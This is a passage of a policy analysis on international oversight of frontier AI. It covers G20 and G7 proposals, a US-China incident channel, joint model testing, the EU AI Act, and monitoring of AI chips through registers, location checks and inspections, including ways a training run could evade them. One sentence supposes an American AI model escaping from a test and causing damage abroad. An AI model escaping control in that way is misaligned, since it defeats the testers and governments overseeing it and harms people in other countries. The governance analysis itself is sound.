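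Some people in the British government envision a two-stage plan. Britain would start with technical standards, many of them already under discussion, that AI companies can largely oversee themselves. A formal international agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

Starting with standards is reasonable because companies can adopt one within months, whereas a treaty needs signatures and ratification. A government that has watched a standard work for a year may also be less afraid of making it binding. But a formal agreement may never follow, in which case companies would continue to supervise themselves. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at UK AISI until August, also expected fully developed standards to take years.

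A British standard would also compete with the minimum internal standards that the companies in the White House accord are to have by 31 January 2027. The G20 leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, usually first meet in December or January and again in March, according to Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa. By March, the largest American companies may already have rules they do not want to rewrite. British officials would then do better to ask for specific additions, such as sending the auditors' findings to allied governments, than to draft a separate standard.

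The leaders are supposed to agree on the pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham told Parliament that this "would be too late" to agree on safeguards. Yet British officials planned to raise the principles only in private conversations at the previous summit in Miami, where Trump hands over the summit presidency. The American hosts had not scheduled a separate session on technology.

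The two statements are compatible if governments use Manchester to celebrate an agreement that a smaller group has already put into practice. One person familiar with the discussions described the approach as something like a "coalition of the willing", after the group of countries that supports Ukraine. Under this approach, Britain could ask willing governments to start sharing test results and incident reports in the spring of 2027, then invite the rest of the G20 to join in November. Politico's reporting does not suggest that Britain has decided to do this.

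The British plan's one real advantage over the September call and the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. This also makes it the most vulnerable of the three, since the G20 works by consensus and either country could block it. Burnham likes to cite Gordon Brown, who gathered the G20 after the 2008 financial crash and won support for tighter financial regulation. But Brown's partners included an American government that was dealing with the same crisis at home and wanted other countries to act, whereas Trump rejects worldwide regulation of AI.

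### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States does talk to China about AI safety when it sees a reason to. American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November.

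No American ally takes part in this dialogue. If an American model escaped from a test and caused damage in both China and France, China would have an agreed channel to the American government, while France would have to rely on ordinary diplomatic contacts. Within a month of agreeing to an incident channel with China, its main rival, the American government declined to join a G7 group that was to exchange the same kind of information among allies.

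The United States has more to gain from explaining an accident with an American AI agent to China than to France. China might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate, which a quick explanation could prevent, whereas France would not retaliate. A channel between two governments also needs no agreement on methods, no staff and no access to models, and either side can decide each time how much to reveal.

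American allies could benefit if the United States and China, which together have over four-fifths of the world's AI compute, agreed on what counts as a serious incident, because other countries could adopt the definition. But those countries would have had no part in writing it, and two rivals who want to protect their secrets may leave out incidents that a smaller country would want to hear about.

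### What middle powers can test on their own

Governments without early access to American models can still do a good deal of testing. They can download open models, and holding the weights lets them test what an attacker could do with those models. They don't need permission for this, and they don't have to reveal their test questions to a company. They can also ask AI companies in their own countries for early access. Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs have signed the Paris Call.

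Governments proceeding without full American support can test closed American models as soon as these go on sale. This is too late to prevent the release, but it still gives useful warning, because open models follow the best closed ones after a delay. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts that delay at three months for certain skills and more than six months in general. If a closed model with safeguards turns out to be very good at hacking in January, a government can expect something similar to be freely available, with no effective safeguards, before the end of the year. Hospitals and banks would have until then to fix their software.

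Such tests cannot cover models like Mythos 5.1, which companies never sell to the public. With other closed models, testers who fail to get past the safeguards can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards are good. Staff at a joint facility of the middle powers would therefore know a lot about open models and older closed ones, but least about the models of greatest concern to governments.

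### Market access and European law

Middle powers might get earlier access by making it a condition of buying models. At Evian, von der Leyen described the EU as "becoming a leading market" for the use of AI in industry, according to The National. A group of governments could announce that their ministries, hospitals and armed forces will buy only models that a joint facility has examined for, say, three weeks. A company that wanted those contracts would have a reason to send its model early and to press Washington to allow it.

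The weakness of this threat is that the buyers need the models too. A country that refuses the best AI system falls behind those that use it, and its companies will complain long before the seller gives in. The threat also has little effect on the American government, which in June was stopping foreigners from using American models. It works best on a company that wants to sell abroad and has its government's permission.

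The EU can act more directly because its AI Act of 2024 covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. In some circumstances the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

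AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should use such laws instead of calling for new institutions. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, responded to the September call by arguing that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said that consistently enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with large fines or even prison for executives, would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

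He is right that the EU does not need to wait for a treaty, and the duty to report incidents already resembles what France wanted from the G7. But the law has gaps as a route to joint testing. A company can keep a dangerous new model off the European market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the Commission then has little basis for demanding it. The Commission must also keep what it learns confidential, so Britain, Canada or Japan would need separate arrangements to see the results. Heavy fines on American companies would also cause a dispute with Washington while Europeans were asking it for access.

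### The Oxford blueprint

Middle powers would depend less on foreign providers if they had a frontier model of their own. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative and other institutions, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build one. They warned that foreign providers might restrict or cut off service, and the American ban did so seven months later.

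Their argument starts from costs. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can share an expense that none of them could bear alone. The memo contains these projections for the leading projects worldwide, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

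A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but the figures for training runs exclude salaries, and a laboratory may undertake several such projects in a year. The figures also assume that past growth rates will continue, while others expect much higher spending. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, anticipated training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the projection for that year. Abecassis and colleagues cite his estimate and acknowledge that their own figures should be treated with caution.

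On computing power, they point to more than €20 billion in EU commitments and to five planned "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The EU money would buy about one leading cluster at the price projected for 2028. By their count, the United States had almost 14 times as much AI compute as the rest of the G7 combined in October 2025. They expect the partnership to make up only part of the difference, through better methods and a narrower focus, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. A partnership of governments would have to be as inventive as those companies while its members negotiated over who pays and where the main sites go.

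Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who were born in Canada or France and have worked in California for years, so it measures how many might feel some attachment to a bridge power rather than how many would move to one.

Abecassis and colleagues concede in the memo's notes that getting enough computing power in practice means using American chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. This is the plan's most serious difficulty, because Washington could obstruct the project by restricting chip exports. Depending on American chips would still be safer than depending on American models. Chips already installed in a European data centre normally keep working after relations worsen, whereas Anthropic's newest models went offline within hours in June.

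The partnership could be useful for joint testing even if its model was behind the frontier. Its testers could examine a large model throughout its training, with full access to the weights and to the people who built it, which is more than UK AISI reportedly gets from any American company. They would learn which warning signs appear early and could look for them in other models. Members could also offer American testers access to their model in return for access to American models, although Washington would find this attractive only if the partnership's model was very good.

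A testing facility alone would be far cheaper. Setting up the national centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would cost less than a twentieth of the projected price of a leading cluster in 2026. The six states that signed in Paris could afford a testing facility without waiting for the G20 or building a model first. They could begin by testing open models and those of the European and Canadian companies that signed with them. They would then have trained staff and secure computers ready if an American laboratory was later willing and free to send its next model.

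## Joint monitoring of computing power

Governments can test a model only after somebody has built it. To learn earlier that a laboratory is training a new one, they would have to monitor AI chips, because the largest training runs use tens of thousands of them for months. No alliance does this. The United States is building parts of a monitoring system by itself, mainly to find out whether American chips have reached China.

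A complete system would register chips, check where they are, send inspectors to data centres and determine what kind of work the chips are doing. Reporting a sale to the register reveals little about a company, while letting a foreign official inspect its computing work reveals much more.

### A register of chips

Every advanced AI chip would get a unique number at the factory, and whoever sold, bought or scrapped it would report this to a common register. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start the register: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He and his colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the register could stay fairly small.

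A register also makes somebody responsible for each chip. If a chip that should be in Malaysia turns up in Shenzhen, the last registered holder has to explain how it got there. This gives every company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the owner of 100,000 registered chips has secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. This works as long as the owner cannot predict which chips will be chosen, but it cannot detect chips that were never registered. Companies bought millions of AI chips before any register existed, so governments would first have to find those through declarations and visits.

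### Checking where a chip is

Governments can check a chip's location without visiting it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a signal arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in the glass fibres that carry internet traffic, so the practical limit is closer to 1,000 km.

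If a chip that its owner may use only in Malaysia responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen, where market vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A signal needs more than 50 milliseconds to travel 8,000 km and back, a difference any server can measure. Belfield therefore gives much too low a figure in writing that a chip moved from Europe to China would take "a few microseconds" longer to answer.

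The owner of a chip can delay its reply to make it seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the network may have been busy. The servers also have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds could easily be in China.

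The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A small computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer promptly while the chip itself was working in China.

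### Inside the data centre

Inspections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start them immediately. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. They need only permission to enter, but this is hard to get because a visitor who sees how a company arranges, connects and cools 100,000 chips learns things its competitors would like to know.

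Belfield would therefore inspect only the largest sites. Inspectors could pick chips or racks at random and check that nobody had interfered with the monitoring equipment, without studying the rest of the building. He recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies would have at least as much to protect.

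An owner can also deceive inspectors. In a case filed in March 2026, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The intermediary in the case had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors say some $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The allegations show why counting servers is not enough. Inspectors would also have to authenticate each chip while they were in the room.

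### What the chips are doing

Even an honest count of chips does not show who is using them or for what. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any, and a data centre can run existing models for customers one week and train a new one the next.

Scher and Thiergart's main answer is "compute accounting", which resembles an audit of a company's books. The data centre records how each chip's hours are used, and somebody checks that the record is true. The owner must then show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

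To check the record, an inspector can repeat part of the declared work on other computers and see whether the results match. But this exposes the company's code and data, so the other computers must be in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

Other methods reveal less but also prove less:

- Inspectors can measure how much power the chips use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would catch a state that is trying hard to cheat.
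- A monitoring body can send small cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with work that nobody has declared. The body learns only whether the chip is in use.
- A secure processor next to each chip can compare the chip's memory with the declared work. One version has an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type in under two years and add it to existing chips.

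They are more hopeful about limits on bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. Many chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange would be 2 terabytes unless the developer found a way to compress it. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes of text, so the slow connection would let the 128 chips serve customers but barely take part in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would have to check that nobody had laid a second cable.

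Similar hardware could help countries test models jointly. Some Nvidia chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where only code that both sides have approved can run. In principle, a British tester could use it to put secret questions about nerve agents to an American company's model without the company seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights. That would settle much of the dispute about whose machines a test should run on. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

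### Why large runs are easier to find

How long a training run takes depends on the amount of computation, the number and speed of the chips, and the share of their speed that the developer manages to use. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and the developer gets half of that in practice. The two columns on the right show a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size one would expect of a frontier model, and a run 500 times smaller:

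| Number of chips | 5×10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | 5.6 hours |
| 5,000 | 6.3 years | 4.6 days |
| 16 | 1,980 years | 4 years |

To train the larger model within a year, a developer needs tens of thousands of chips and the power lines and cooling to run them, which outsiders can notice. Belfield expects that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need a data centre with about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

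The same arithmetic shows how complete the accounting has to be. If the owner of 100,000 chips can explain 95% of the chips' working time over a year, the remaining 5% equals about 18 days of work by the whole data centre, or nearly 8×10^25 FLOP. That is too little to complete the larger run in secret but enough to complete the smaller one almost 80 times.

### How a run could escape notice

A developer could use chips that the monitoring body does not know about. China makes some of its own, and smugglers bring in others. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips would take more than three years to complete the frontier run but only 23 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart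 would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and buildings are easy to disguise.

A developer could also split the run between sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as one site with 100,000. If slow connections between them wasted half the chips' time, the frontier run would take about 230 days instead of 116, which a patient government might accept. Inspectors would then also have to watch fairly small sites, and there are many more of those.

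Better training methods weaken any limit on computation. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the FLOP, the run needs only 10,000 chips for 116 days. A limit that once covered only the most dangerous models would gradually stop covering them unless somebody lowered it every year or so.

Finally, training is becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is also what the chips do when they serve customers. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and acknowledged that governments might later have to monitor the other stages too. Laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement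 learning, so methods that only distinguish training from serving customers have probably become less useful since 2024.

### An agency that controls access to chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would write safety standards, monitor members' compliance and help members benefit from AI. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and the agency would monitor the companies' large projects, remotely at first. Later, it would send its own auditors into data centres. He prefers this to an earlier proposal for an organisation that would certify whole countries instead of inspecting firms and sites.

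The remote checks would hide the content of the work from the agency. States would share some summary information about their data centres with each other. Belfield admits that the methods for protecting companies' secrets during a visit still need research and trials.

States would have a strong reason to join, because under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's inspections. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, since its chips would fall behind within a few years. Almost the whole supply chain is in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five governments could make the threat credible.

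The threat would work well against a country like Saudi Arabia, which has to import its chips. It would hardly work against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and the other suppliers depend on the United States for security. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, since Chinese membership would raise fears of espionage. If China is outside the agency and the United States can ignore it, the agency would mostly inspect countries with little computing power.

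He expected the agency to grow out of the International Network over years or decades. The national institutes would first test the new models of 2025, then share what they learned, including confidential notices that a company was about to start a training run. But the Network has worked only on methods and public models, so it has not reached the stage that the rest of his plan depends on.

### A Chinese-American ban

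In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California propose stopping the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction.

Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B each took four to five times that much computation.

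Owners could keep up to 16 chips at a site without monitoring. As the table shows, such a site would need about four years to reach the banned level. But 100 of these sites, linked without any loss of efficiency, would reach it in about two weeks, so inspectors would still have to look for groups of small sites that work together.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would form an Executive Council to govern it, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Intelligence services and police would search for chips using supply records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. Each country could also gather information independently, because neither would fully trust a joint inspectorate. Scher and colleagues admit that these measures could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its lead.

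Either of the two powers could prevent the agreement by refusing to join. Other states would get access to AI for permitted purposes if they joined, but if they refused, they would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. Britain or Japan might find this worse than having no agreement, since the council could admit them later but would not have to. According to the draft itself, the political will to implement the agreement does not yet exist.

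### A set of methods without an institution

Scher and Thiergart's report, written a year before the draft agreement, describes how states could check on each other but does not settle who would run the system. It groups the methods by what a government wants to know: where the chips are, whether a data centre is carrying out a large training run, and whether the model being tested is the one the company uses.

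They had the United States and China in mind, each checking that the other kept a promise. Inspectors could come from either side or from a body that both accepted. How much the inspectors saw would depend on the method, and states could choose between better technology and more access. For example, a state would have to let inspectors into its data centres unless it could wait for chips that reliably prove their location.

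That choice is a useful way to think about negotiations, but for now it is rather one-sided. Most of the methods need years of research before anyone can use them, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, so a government that wanted strong checks in 2026 would have to demand a lot of access.

The three designs differ most in who can refuse:

| | Belfield | Draft agreement | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
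| Who inspects | National regulators, later also the agency's auditors | A technical body, along with American and Chinese intelligence services | Either side, or a body that both accept |
| Who sees the data | The agency, without the content of the work; members share summaries | The coalition's authorities; the United States and China also collect their own | Depends on the method, from only whether a chip is busy to the code itself |
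| Who can refuse | Any state, but importers lose access to chips | The United States and China; others risk sanctions or disruption | Any state, because the methods need some cooperation |

### Has any government proposed such a body?

According to Belfield, several academics, companies, states and leaders, including the Pope and the UN secretary-general, called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, but there was no substantive proposal at the time. A French government commission later recommended a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. That body would have judged models rather than monitored chips.

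The governments' initiatives of 2026 did not come much closer to joint monitoring. The institution that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders called for in September was to respond to what models can do. As far as their published terms show, that call, the French G7 proposal and the Paris Call included neither a common register of chips nor international inspections of data centres. The detailed public plans have come from researchers, and no government seems to have formally adopted one, though there may be confidential proposals.

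### The Chip Security Act

While researchers designed international systems, the US Congress worked on a national one. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. His version gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require a location check on every advanced AI chip before export. It would have let the secretary keep a register, much like Belfield's, of where each exported chip was and who was using it. It also required the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways of checking what work the chips were doing and of changing how stolen chips functioned.

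The bill became milder on its way through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install location technology or a remote off switch. It accepted some of their existing security practices instead, and let the commerce secretary grant exemptions if a rule threatened American competitiveness.

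By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures. The Trump administration had commented on the measures but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, gave it on 3 December, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The agreed version would require advanced chips sent abroad to have either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". The second option may be much weaker, because an owner's list of chips is only as reliable as the owner. In early December the act was not yet law, as Congress still had to pass the defence bill. But Congress has done so every year for half a century, and the act had already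 survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes.

A separate bill passed by the Senate would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports of chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These payments may be worthwhile. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for many kinds of checks, and an employee who has seen the chips leave the building would know they had been moved even if someone faked a signal.

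### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Transformer cited court cases, market stalls and a Financial Times investigation as evidence that chips had been diverted. Nvidia and others in an industry group also argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible.

Critics outside the company worried about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US encryption chip with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip, and hardly anybody bought it. The organisation fears that a mechanism added to satisfy the government would give hackers a new way in. It also doubts that location checks would work on a large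 scale.

The comparison is fair for an off switch, or for chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission, which Belfield lists as a possible control. Whoever held that power, or stole it, could shut down an ally's data centre. The comparison is less convincing for location checks. According to Grunewald, the timing method relies on modern chips' existing ability to prove their identity, so it need not add a new way to control them.

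Nvidia itself weakened the argument that tracking might be impossible. In December 2025 it presented software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers install it themselves and that it cannot switch a chip off. At first, customers could decline to use it, so Jacobs expected it to have little effect on smuggling.

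Nvidia has since made the program harder to decline. In November 2026 it required the program for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, three days before Huang was to testify to the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The program is to show American export inspectors which chips a company has and where they are, and Nvidia will also visit customers' sites.

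TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as a single developer uses for the frontier run in the example above. Nvidia announced no penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company also gave no starting date and did not explain how the inspections would establish a chip's location.

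Location data also do not show who is renting the chips. Commerce Department rules have restricted remote access to advanced chips since 19 November. Eastland describes them as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models. Enforcing such rules requires cloud companies to know their customers and somebody to check what those customers are doing. American policy is therefore moving from where chips are towards how they are used, but only for chips in other countries.

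### Monitoring others and accepting inspection

The American measures show that governments can require a good deal of compute monitoring without an international body, but also how one-sided that monitoring can be. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, including those sent to allies. A data centre in Amsterdam may have to prove to American officials where its chips are, but Dutch officials get no right to ask the same of a data centre in Texas. Since most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the act leaves out most of what an international inspectorate would need to see.

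A government that monitors other countries' chips gains information and reveals few secrets. Letting other countries inspect its own chips reveals more and brings it little information, so it makes sense only as part of an exchange. But America's allies have little to offer in return. They do not have enough computing power for the United States to worry about a secret training run in Canada or France, and Washington can already find out where many of their chips are through export rules and Nvidia.

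The United States could gain more from a monitoring agreement with China than from one with its allies, because it very much wants to know what is happening in Chinese data centres. But an agreement with China would also carry considerable risk, because China is the country from which American companies most want to hide their methods. An agreement among allies would be safe but bring Washington little, which is probably the main reason no alliance runs a monitoring body.

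Americans could also reasonably argue that such a body is unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart themselves point out that if export controls and good computer security preserve the American lead, Washington can regulate frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while. It would not need to inspect anyone else, since nobody else could build a comparable model. This argument depends on the size of the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Controls that preserve so short a lead do not remove the need for an agreement with China, though they may strengthen the American position in negotiating one.

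The argument also overlooks that the allies worry less about a hidden data centre in another allied country than about a new American model that they will hear of only when it goes on sale. To learn of it sooner, they would need early notice of large training runs in the United States. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report such runs to their government, which could have passed a summary to allies without letting foreign inspectors into any building. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

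The United States is now asking more of its allies without offering them such a notice. The Match Act, another measure in the defence package, would further restrict what companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan can sell to China. ASML expects China to account for about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. American officials are to negotiate with the allied governments first, but the act then directs the administration to apply the controls abroad anyway, so the Dutch and the Japanese will negotiate knowing that the result is largely fixed.

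They do have some leverage. The United States cannot make the most advanced chips without Dutch and Japanese equipment and, for now, Taiwanese factories. Together, these suppliers could ask for access to a common register in return for helping to enforce American controls. Belfield's design relies on these same countries, though he assumes they will act with Washington. Trying to bargain with Washington would be a considerable risk, because Taiwan and Japan depend on American military protection.

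Belfield also discusses a more ambitious arrangement, in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together in secure, jointly run facilities. Monitoring would be much simpler, since the partners would own the computers and could see what was running on them. But the American companies would have to give up their most valuable work to a common project, or at least share it. Belfield would start with a pilot and add the companies' own projects only near the end.

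A much smaller trial would be possible without American inspectors or laboratories. Britain, France and Japan could let each other's officials inspect their public supercomputers. A host team could secretly run a small training job among ordinary work while a visiting team tried to find it, first with power readings alone and then with more access. The governments would learn how often the inspectors missed the job and how many of the host's secrets they picked up. Scher and Thiergart say governments need to start developing mutually trusted data centres early, and a trial like this would be a cheap way to begin.

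## What the laboratories gain and lose

Governments can test unreleased models together only if the laboratories provide them, whereas Britain, France and Japan could inspect one another's supercomputers without any company's help. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories repeatedly called for outside testing, and some wanted it to be international. But they had quite different arrangements in mind, and several of their plans would give allied governments no more access than they already have.

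### Who gains and who loses

A joint facility that tested models before release would affect the four main groups in roughly these ways:

| | Leading US laboratories | Smaller or non-US laboratories | US government | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release delay | Lose sales, and part of their lead if rivals don't wait | Gain if only the leaders wait | Risks some of the lead over China | Get models later, but have time to fix software |
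| Trade secrets | Have the most to lose | Have less to lose, but fewer people to guard it | Wants American methods to stay at home | Learn about models, but reveal what they fear |
| Liability | Can use a good result in court, but a warning can count against them | Could go bankrupt over one large claim | Gets blamed if a model it cleared does harm | Get blamed too, without having the power to stop a release |
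| Foreign markets | Could pass one test instead of several | Can sell independence from American suppliers | Wants exports, and the option to stop them | Want access that nobody can switch off |
| Security | Get free help with finding flaws, at some risk of leaks | Get help they could not afford | Loses part of its head start | Hear about dangers before attackers do |
| Public trust | Can show that others checked their claims | Benefit most from a respected certificate | Has to admit that outside checks are useful | Can judge risks without taking Washington's word |

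A delay hurts a laboratory less when its rivals have to wait too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 30-day test that only it undergoes uses up a third of its lead. If the rival also has to wait 30 days, neither gains on the other, though both lose some sales and some of their lead over China. A leading laboratory therefore has good reason to prefer a facility that is compulsory for everyone to a voluntary one that mainly slows down the volunteers.

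How far testing sets a company back also depends on what the company may do while it waits. During a release test, its researchers can carry on building the next model, so the delays don't add up from one model to the next. They can add up if the company may not use the new model in its own research, since models now help with that work. Anthropic's Claude, for example, already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. Elon Musk also distinguished research from release in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow down but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

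Testing can help a company in court or hurt it. If a model passes and later does harm, the company can cite the test as evidence that it was careful. But if testers had warned about the flaw that caused the harm, their report becomes the best evidence against the company. Ideally, a company would want a passed test to protect it from lawsuits altogether, but Amodei does not ask for that in the principles for AI legislation he published on 30 November. Under those principles, companies would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the safety rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

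### Smaller laboratories

Whether testing helps or harms smaller companies depends mostly on where the exemption threshold is set. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. His example was SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

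Critics of Amodei's testing plan don't believe it would work this way. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, likened it to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market.

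An exemption addresses the complaint about cost, but it does little to help a company whose open-weight models are capable enough to count as frontier. If testers find a flaw in a closed model, the developer can add a filter even after release, but nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. A careful tester would therefore have to be stricter with open models, which may well be justified on safety grounds but would also protect the companies that sell closed ones.

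Non-American laboratories benefit commercially when allies distrust American suppliers. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, went to Evian hoping to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships to all G7 countries, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He was offering governments ownership of their models, data and computers, days after Washington had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. A joint facility that made American models seem more dependable would weaken his sales pitch, although its certificate might also help Cohere win customers who had never heard of the company.

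### What governments want from the companies

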